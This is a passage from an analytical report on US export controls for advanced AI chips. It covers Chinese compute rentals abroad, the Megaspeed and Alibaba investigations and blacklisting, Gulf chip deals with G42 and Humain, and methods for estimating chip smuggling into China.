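A Chinese company that expects to rent thousands of chips reserves them years ahead, and Tan mentions contracts of five to seven years. The customer may pay much of the price in advance, which helps a small cloud company order servers it could not otherwise afford. The cloud company buys the servers and legally owns them.

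The cloud company can install the servers in a co-location center, whose operator provides space, power and cooling for other companies' machines, instead of in a building of its own. The operator may not know who the cloud company's customers are, and the server maker may know only what the cloud company has told it about them.

Once the servers are running, the customer's engineers log in from China and train their model. They can later run it on whatever chips they have in China. Cloud companies can monitor what customers do, but they generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy. A renter can therefore train almost any model that fits on the cluster. INF Tech's models were for finance and science. Tan considers rented chips sufficient for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis, but not for autonomous weapons, which need chips where they operate.

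Tencent's 15,000 B200s have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s. The rent comes to $80,000 per chip, twice what Epoch AI assumes a B300 costs to buy, although it presumably also pays for power, networking and staff.

If INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about as fast as B200s, its cluster has two and a half times the computing power of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3, and a skilled developer could train a good model from scratch by renting a cluster that size. Tan describes the chips as enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This may be true of the largest American models.

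### Megaspeed and Alibaba

The rental that has caused the most trouble in Washington involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), another Reuters report, its founders registered it in 2015 as 7Road International. It became Megaspeed in March 2023 and an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore-registered company. She was still chief executive in mid-2025, but Megaspeed says she left that August.

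Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Grunewald. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

Much of the money seems to have come from Alibaba. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in the region, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. In return, Apex received a claim on some of their assets. The source said such prepayments are common between data center companies and their customers. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its entire business to Apex, according to the Financial Times. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (roughly $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024.

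Grunewald thinks it looks almost as if Megaspeed were a Chinese company or Alibaba owned the chips. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China.

The license requirement, however, depends on where a buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and paying in advance or holding a pledge does not make a customer a parent. If Megaspeed's headquarters were in Singapore, it could buy chips for use in Malaysia without a license and rent them to Alibaba. If people in China actually ran the company, BIS could argue that its headquarters were there and that it had needed licenses since 2023. If Megaspeed defaulted and Apex took the pledged servers, that transfer would require a license because Apex has a Chinese parent.

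### The investigations

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations. According to the Commerce and Justice Departments, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials that month and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

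The New York Times gave a different account, reporting that Jeff Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who heads BIS, abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. According to Grunewald's summary of the press reports, Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted Commerce officials to ask what was going on. Both accounts may describe the same events, since BIS could have ended its own inquiry when the Justice Department took over, but they suggest very different motives for ending it.

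Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says no other country had asked for the investigation. The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses related to such declarations, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

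Some US officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent chips to China. The company categorically denies this and says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. An audit by Nvidia has not publicly settled the matter. Some officials also suspect Alice Huang of working with Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects this, and Reuters could not verify it or reach her for comment.

### The fight over the blacklist

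A committee led by the Commerce Department, with members from the State, Defense and Energy departments, decides which companies go on the Entity List. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months (Broadband Breakfast, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). But "Commerce has the pen," he said (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026).

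Curi and Caputo's sources say Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted action against Megaspeed for a year because he feared escalating the trade war with China. They also say Bessent confronted him about it in the White House Situation Room, but the Commerce Department denies that this conversation took place. President Trump treated the dispute as a difference over China policy. He said one of the two men "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

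The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, along with Apex, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and three other companies. They now need a license for anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the decision.

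The immediate effect on Megaspeed's purchases is probably small, because Nvidia had refused to sell to it since June 2025. Its existing servers can keep running, though American spare parts for them now need a license too.

The affair also weakened the most influential opponent of tighter controls, at least for a time. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that he had been a key driver of the argument for selling chips to China and that the revelations had called it into question. BIS released the remote access rule four days after he resigned. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, the day the US blacklisted Megaspeed (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

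### Renting compared with owning

A chip rented abroad trains a model as well as an identical chip in China, and the developer can take the resulting weights home. The developer's distance from the data center matters little during training because most of the data moves between chips in the same building.

The main advantage of rental for the US government is that it can still influence how the chips are used. It can press the owner to end the contract, or it can refuse to license the next generation of chips. It has no such influence over a chip smuggled into China, which the owner can resell or use in a closed military network. But cutting off access only prevents future use. If Alibaba lost access to its rented chips, it would still have the models it had already trained on them.

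Tan suggests that rentals could also help US intelligence agencies learn what Chinese developers are capable of, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. This argument is stronger for rentals from Amazon or Microsoft than for rentals from a company like Megaspeed. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries because the US government can see less there.

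### Does rental keep Chinese companies dependent?

Nvidia argues that access to American chips ties foreign developers to American technology. The argument applies to rental too, since a developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia keeps writing software for CUDA. Tan sets out the resulting case for saving a cutoff for an emergency, which is that Washington can use that threat only once. Tan also describes several risks of cutting off access too early. China, which makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, could restrict rare earths again or speed up its own chip production. Data centers in Southeast Asia might also turn to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, though for now China has few to export.

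Supporters of restrictions reply that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip but allow the sale of its computing power. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. Rentals also weaken Washington's bargaining position on chip sales, because a Chinese company that can rent B200s in Japan has less need for H200s at home. That may be one reason Beijing was willing to hold up H200 imports.

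The reply is stronger if the aim is to delay Chinese frontier models. As with licensed chip sales, Chinese companies get the compute well before any dependence develops, and that dependence helps Washington only if it is willing to use it. The argument about dependence is still a good reason to prefer licensed rentals to a complete ban. A Chinese company is more exposed to American pressure if it needs a license that BIS can decline to extend than if it can rent freely.

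### What the November rule is likely to change

Koren expects the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting any single company would. This seems right, because a blacklisted cloud company's customers can switch to another provider, whereas the new license requirement applies to data centers everywhere, even in Japan, which is not one of the five countries the rule singles out as diversion risks.

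The largest rentals far exceed the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. Tencent's 15,000 B200s amount to 45 times the limit, and INF Tech's cluster to about seven times. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are well known, so a data center that rents to them directly can't plausibly claim not to know they are Chinese. New clusters of this size will now probably need a license, and Chinese developers' access to Nvidia's next generation of chips will depend heavily on how many licenses BIS grants.

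The rule will have less effect on the chips that reached Southeast Asia during the lull, because the stated penalty for existing data centers without a license applies only to future exports. An operator with a prepaid contract for several years might accept that penalty. The rule may therefore have little effect on Chinese training in 2027 but a much larger one in later years, as those chips become outdated.

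Smaller or less open customers have other ways to keep access. Tan warned months before the rule that a developer could spread its work over several clusters, rent through shell companies whose real owners are hard to identify, or disguise its location with a virtual private network. The threshold for linked data centers makes the first method less useful for a single large training run, but whether the other two work depends on how carefully cloud companies check their customers. BIS has limited means to check customers itself. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that work on physical exports was already stretching the bureau.

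The exemption for commercial recommender systems is another possible gap. A company can use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a data center operator that doesn't monitor its customers' work could not tell the difference. A start-up could also move to Singapore, where many Chinese companies have set up offices to reduce their exposure to the conflict with Washington. The rule applies based on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, so a company that truly relocated might fall outside it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November that the country does not want companies to use it as a conduit around US controls.

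The largest remaining gap is that the rule does not cover chips in American data centers. Tan predicted that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to consider renting in the United States. The companies would be easier to watch there, but they could train the same models.

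## The risk of diversion through the Middle East

The main AI chip buyers in the Persian Gulf are G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Both are backed by governments, whereas the companies in Southeast Asia suspected of smuggling chips or renting them to Chinese developers are mostly private and often little known. The public evidence does not show that either G42 or Humain has sent AI chips to China. American officials and members of Congress worry about the two companies because both want so many chips and because G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies.

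### Money, power and Chinese partners

Large AI clusters need capital and electricity, and the Gulf states have plenty of both because of their sovereign wealth funds and cheap gas and solar power. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, a joint project with the United States. It will be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). By comparison, all of Thailand's data centers together have a capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. The campus will include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies.

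Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, which would cost $24 billion at $40,000 each. An order that size from a small Singapore company would be an obvious warning sign, but a state-backed company building a national data center has an ordinary reason to place one.

The Gulf states also do a lot of business with China, which buys much of their oil, and Huawei sells telecom equipment across the region. The UAE is a trading hub, so goods often pass through it on their way elsewhere.

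### From licenses to license-free chips

Exports of AI chips to the Gulf states have needed a license since November 2023, when BIS extended its controls to country groups D:1 and D:4. The countries affected include Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to a 2023 summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. BIS kept enforcing this requirement after it shelved the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Chips sold to a company in Abu Dhabi therefore needed a license throughout this period, while chips sold to one in Singapore or Malaysia usually did not.

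In October 2024, BIS created an alternative to individual licenses for data centers in countries where AI chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). An operator could apply once for a particular site and then receive chips there without a license for each shipment. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2024), applicants had to list their current and potential customers, disclose dealings with blacklisted organizations, and describe how much compute each use would need. They also had to show that no equipment from prohibited suppliers would enter the data center. The operator's government had to give the US government assurances about the safe use of the chips.

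Approved operators would report to BIS every six months on their chips, their customers and how those customers used the chips. US officials could inspect their sites. BIS could also forbid an operator to sell computing power above a set limit to companies or countries of concern, a restriction similar to the one the November 2026 rule later imposed everywhere. BIS expected only about ten applications.

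The Trump administration negotiated directly with the Gulf governments and in 2025 reached a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. That November, hours after a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain. A GB300 is at least as fast as a B200, so 35,000 of them have the computing power of at least about 80,000 H100s.

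Approvals are easier to document than deliveries. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had installed chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, or about 6,800 H100s, and had licenses to add almost three times that capacity. G42 expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to operate in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

In July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from D:4 and added it to A:5, a group otherwise made up of NATO members and other close allies. The UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. The table shows who in the UAE can now receive AI chips, based on the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The last column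 refers to Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that covers many other sensitive goods, including some military ones.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No license | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No license | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 | No |
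| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License, with a promise of favorable review | No |
| Other companies | License, unless BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them |

BIS justified the change mainly by citing the US alliance with the UAE. It mentioned the UAE's role in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and Emirati investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. It also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer there.

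G42 and Core42 have until April 6, 2027 to become US companies, or they will have to apply to keep their status. The rule does not specify what becoming a US company involves. In July 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. Selling a minority stake would not alone give the company an American parent or headquarters.

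### The Gulf in the November 2026 rule

None of the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks in November 2026 is in the Gulf, but this does not mean that BIS considers the Gulf safer. Naming Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman would have changed little, because chip exports to them already required licenses. All five are in Country Group D:4, and Morrison Foerster notes that the rule restores the license requirement for that group.

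The UAE is different because it left Country Group D:4 in July, and BIS does not mention it in the rule's official summary. So G42 can apparently still receive chips without a license, while a Malaysian cloud company now has to apply for one.

The new limit on serving Chinese customers applies everywhere, including the Gulf. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed it in part 744 of the regulations, and under the July rule, approved status in the UAE does not override part 744. G42 should therefore need a license if it knows it will use incoming chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. That is about 330 B200s, or less than 1 percent of a 35,000-chip cluster.

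### G42 and its Chinese ties

American officials feared that advanced technology could reach China through G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pressed the company to cut its ties with Chinese companies, including Huawei, which had supplied G42's technology infrastructure. According to Fortune (2023), the Times also mentioned a classified CIA report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. The Decoder reports that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon.

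Xiao said that G42 had always handled data carefully. In December 2023 he told the Financial Times that G42 had to choose between the United States and China and would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware. Huawei had already supplied G42 with servers and other data center equipment, and ending new purchases was a smaller step than removing that equipment.

In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. He wrote that the company maintained "active relationships with blacklisted entities", including Huawei. G42 categorically denied the letter's allegations of links to the Chinese government and its defense industry, according to SpaceWar.

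Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, after consulting both governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei. His comment suggests US officials believed G42 had changed suppliers, but it is weaker evidence than an inspection of G42's data centers would be.

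The Financial Times reported a more serious allegation in October 2025. It said US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The newspaper cited two sources, according to Middle East Eye. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, says the missiles were the PL-15 and PL-17.

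If the report is correct, G42 passed militarily useful technology to a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned. But the alleged transfer involved missile technology, not AI chips, and happened before G42 promised to distance itself from China. G42 issued a general denial of ties to China's defense industry in 2024, before this claim was made. A report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee repeats the missile allegation, but it relies on what was "reportedly" found, so it should not count as an independent source. It also describes G42's relationships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI.

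### Humain

Humain's record with China has drawn less attention than G42's, and the main question is how many chips it will receive. Its largest announced partner is the American company xAI, which Elon Musk has said will build a 500-megawatt data center with it. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller program of up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, less than 5 percent of the 600,000 Humain had said it would buy. The first phase is due to start by the end of the year, and larger deployments are planned from mid-2027. Saudi Arabia did not get the exemptions that the UAE received in July, so BIS can still refuse Humain's next order or attach conditions to it.

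### Chips shipped onward

Someone in the Gulf could resell chips to China, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did from Southeast Asia. In January 2025 Reuters quoted an anonymous source who said organized smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. But none of the American, Singaporean or Taiwanese criminal cases described earlier is known to involve shipments through the Gulf.

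A small trading company in Dubai is more likely to smuggle AI chips than Stargate UAE is. The trader needs a license for the chips, and the exemption for approved companies applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. But a trader could lie about the end user, as buyers in Singapore allegedly did.

Stealing chips from the big campus would be harder. They come in liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a ton, American companies are due to operate Stargate UAE, and a missing rack would show up in the data center's power use and workload. Inspections and automatic location checks could add to these safeguards.

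### Rental to Chinese companies

G42 could keep every chip in Abu Dhabi and still help Chinese developers by renting out time on them. Freifeld says this possibility was one reason licenses for G42 and similar companies were contentious within the US government. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, describes the same fear among critics of the July rule. Their concern is about what G42 could do rather than a known contract like Tencent's in Japan or Alibaba's with Megaspeed.

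Before November 2026, BIS had more control over rentals of computing power in the Gulf than in Southeast Asia because it could set limits on customers in each chip license. It gave up that power for G42 in July. All end users still had to be on the approved list, but this probably did not prevent rentals, since BIS had long held that providing computing power over a network was not an export. For the next four months, the published rules set no clear limit on how much ordinary commercial computing G42 could sell to Chinese companies, although its agreements with the US government may have included one.

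The November rule closed most of that gap. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai cannot easily buy the chips itself, because companies with a Chinese parent need a license wherever they are located, as Crowell & Moring explains in a summary of BIS guidance from May 2026.

### Theft of model weights

American companies will probably use Gulf data centers to serve their models to customers in the region, so they will have to keep copies of the weights there. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who copied the weights would have the trained model without needing the chips to train it. The public case against G42 does not include any such theft from a Gulf data center. The concern is that an Emirati or Chinese intelligence service would want the weights and might have access to the data centers' staff or buildings.

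Counting chips does not reveal whether someone has copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the hardware in place. The October 2024 program asked operators for plans covering cybersecurity, staff vetting, the logging of activity and physical access. American operators can also encrypt the weights and limit how many employees can access them. US export rules add little protection, because BIS never enforced its control on the weights of advanced models and has now rescinded it, so protecting the weights is mainly up to the companies.

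### Transfer of know-how

G42's engineers will learn from American partners how to build and run large clusters, and could pass that knowledge on to Chinese companies. The missile allegation, that G42 shared technology with a business partner, concerns this kind of risk. It is the most specific public claim against the company, but it rests on anonymous accounts of intelligence that the US government has not released.

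Know-how is also the hardest of these to monitor. The 2024 program let BIS bar people working for blacklisted organizations from a data center, but inspectors cannot check what an engineer tells a former colleague. BIS seems to trust G42 with know-how less than it trusts American companies. It allowed G42 to receive AI chips without a license but left the company out of Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some sensitive technology as well as goods.

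### How the record compares with Southeast Asia's

The evidence of diversion through Southeast Asia is much stronger than for the Middle East, and includes guilty pleas, detailed indictments and seized servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate in early December 2026 that "computers were smuggled" to China with Nvidia chips in them (Combs, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells US Senate 'computers were smuggled' to China*). He had previously denied that such diversion was happening.

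The license requirement probably accounts for part of the difference. A smuggler who could order servers in Malaysia without a license had little reason to apply for one in the UAE. The Gulf's largest orders are also recent, so there has been less time to divert those chips or to detect any diversion.

Investigators and companies have also been looking harder for diversion in Asia. In July 2026 Nvidia stepped up its checks on buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. The lack of known cases in the Gulf is therefore some evidence that diversion there has been smaller, but very weak evidence of what G42 or Humain will do with several hundred thousand chips.

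### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales can argue that a large campus is easy to inspect. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used replica servers to fool an auditor, but nobody could do that in a working 1-gigawatt cluster whose American operators use the chips every day. Diversion is less likely if the chips are concentrated in Abu Dhabi than if they are spread among dozens of small cloud companies.

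The companies also have a lot to lose. G42 needs American chips, software and partners for its main project, and its license-free access expires in 2027. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism of the July rule "inaccurate", and the company says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

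The other main argument is that the Gulf states would turn to Huawei if Washington refused to sell them chips. This was persuasive in 2024, when the question was whose servers and network equipment G42 would install, but it is weaker for AI chips, at least for now. If Humain's 600,000 chips were as fast as B200s, they would have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for everything Huawei will make in 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei could supply a small project and win a foothold in the region, but it could not replace Nvidia there. The argument will be stronger if Chinese production grows as much as Epoch AI's optimistic scenario allows.

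### The case against

The projects are so large that even a small leak would matter. If 5 percent of a 35,000-chip cluster served a Chinese developer, that developer would have the equivalent of about 4,000 H100s, twice the computing power that DeepSeek used to train V3.

Some of the safeguards also depend on people with an interest in the outcome. The 2024 program relied partly on assurances from the host government, but G42's chairman is one of that government's most senior security officials. If G42 broke its promises, he would be both chairman of the company under investigation and a senior official in the government investigating it.

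The July rule made outside checks less certain. BIS's published approval of G42 does not include the 2024 program's customer reports or inspections, though the two governments may have agreed on similar terms elsewhere. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room for internal debate, because nobody has to approve each shipment.

Critics also question why the administration made these concessions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, says that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought a 49 percent stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. These dealings would be a reason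 to doubt that officials weighed the risks impartially, but they are not evidence that chips went to China.

The case against G42 as a source of AI chips or compute for China rests on motive and opportunity, and no diversion has been proven so far. This supports imposing conditions that outsiders can check, such as regular reports on customers and a right to inspect, more strongly than it supports refusing to sell at all. BIS can require such conditions for renewing G42's access on April 6, 2027.

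## How much diversion there has been

Researchers use customs data, audits, court papers and Chinese online shops to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. Two estimates from 2026 cover the period through the end of 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts the total at about 450,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* puts it at 660,000. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

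Both estimates cover only chips that physically entered China. Chinese companies probably rent more computing power abroad than those chips provide, but estimates of how much they rent are even rougher.

### Customs records that do not match

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, customs officers in both countries should record it. Isabel Juniewicz compared the two sets of records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI study from September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

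Smuggling could easily produce this pattern. In 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to ship American AI chips, so an exporter without one has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs. Selling such chips is legal in China, so the importer has less to hide. When Malaysia seized the servers in October 2026, the exporter had declared them as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

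The number of chips in the $3.2 billion gap depends on the price per chip. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per chip including its share of the server. At that price, the gap would be roughly 95,000 chips. At $25,000, the price per chip in Epoch AI's figures for the Aperia case, it would be 128,000. At $50,000, which some buyers in China have paid on the black market, it would be 64,000. If half of the 95,000 chips were B200s, all 95,000 together would have the computing power of about 165,000 H100s.

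This assumes that the whole gap consists of AI servers, but some of it, possibly a lot, may be ordinary trade. Customs services usually record an import by the country where the goods were made, but an export by the destination the exporter declares. Suppose a factory in Penang sells office servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells them to Shanghai. China then records an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Such resales are common. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts Hong Kong's imports of chips and servers at $66.9 billion in 2023 and notes that traders re-export much of this to the mainland.

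The same convention can hide smuggling. A server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's statistics as Taiwanese, unless the importer names Malaysia as its origin. The gap may therefore include a lot of lawful trade and leave out a lot of smuggling. It also leaves out chips that went through other countries and chips that the importer described falsely in China as well.

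Differences in valuation can't explain much of the gap. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, but those add only a few percent, and the Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one. But large gaps also occur in the chip trade without any crime. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States imports about 15 percent of the world's chips, yet the country reports only 3 percent of world chip imports.

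Other evidence makes smuggling through Malaysia more plausible but doesn't show how much there was. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics chips in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese data in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). But Malaysia was also building large data centers, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that customs codes alone do not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. The trade data therefore hardly support a stronger phrase than Juniewicz's "consistent with". In one specific case, the server maker Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had been shipped to Malaysia, as TechSpot reported in *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

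### The missing Megaspeed chips

An audit can avoid these problems by comparing what a customer bought with what is in its data centers. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and located about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. The 50,000 unaccounted for were worth about $1.7 billion. According to Grunewald, Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

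Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not said how many it found there. Jensen Huang went further and said the company had "counted every one".

The first count is therefore a poor estimate of smuggling, because a missing chip may be in storage. The second count would be more convincing if Nvidia published the numbers and locations. It would still be odd for a cloud company to keep tens of thousands of chips in warehouses, though there are innocent explanations, such as a data center that opened late.

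Even a complete count would show only where the chips were when the auditors came. In late November, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive, though those chips may not have come from Megaspeed.

Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China through Chinese companies. Grunewald, who relays the report, says it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. If the claim is true, she helped move about half as many chips as Epoch AI estimates all smugglers moved through 2025. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips, and no court has examined the claim about Huang.

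### What the cases add up to

Epoch AI's list of reported cases from 2024 and 2025 totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 80,000 of the chips and Megaspeed for the disputed 50,000. These two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power on the list because many of their chips were Blackwells. Aperia accounts for about 10,000 chips, and the smallest case involves a college student with six chips.

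Epoch AI does not treat this total as a minimum, because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. A stricter count would include only chips that prosecutors specifically say got there. In the Supermicro case, that means $510 million worth of servers, or 10,000 to 16,000 chips depending on the price. The Hao Global and Janford Realtor cases add about 2,200. Together, the three cases support a minimum of roughly 12,000 to 18,000 chips, about a tenth of the full list. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), written for C4ADS, identifies 56 chips in Chinese procurement records, too few to change this minimum much.

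The true number is almost certainly far higher than this minimum, because criminal cases take a long time to become public. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, so investigators may already know of other schemes from 2025.

### Sales, installations and electricity

Another approach is to take all the chips that Nvidia and its competitors have sold, subtract those with a known owner, and treat the rest as suspect. Nvidia does not consistently publish sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* infers them from Nvidia's revenue, estimated prices and the company's remarks to investors.

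Subtracting cataloged computing power from the total leaves a remainder far too large to be a useful estimate of diversion. The data set behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and nearly all of the rest must be in ordinary data centers that nobody has cataloged. Figures for China are especially incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds.

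Counting chips by owner works better, because large cloud companies disclose much about their purchases, but at best it gives a very high upper limit on smuggling. Even a small error in the count can exceed the estimated number of smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI discovered in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the category "Other", which had inflated the category by around 1 million H100-equivalents. The error was only about 5 percent of the world total, but it was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling to China.

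Electricity is a better check on a single buyer. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a B200 needs about 2. Grunewald used this check on OBON, whose reported orders looked too large for Thailand's data centers. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips would have needed about 100 megawatts if they were running, but no power if they were stored in a warehouse.

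A mismatch of this kind shows that a company is not using its chips where it says it is, but it does not show where the chips went. The method can detect only large discrepancies, because a data center's power supply also serves other machines and operators often build capacity before they need it.

### Estimating the smuggling nobody caught

To estimate total diversion, researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. They usually set a range for each uncertain quantity, have a computer calculate the total many thousands of times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and look at the spread of results.

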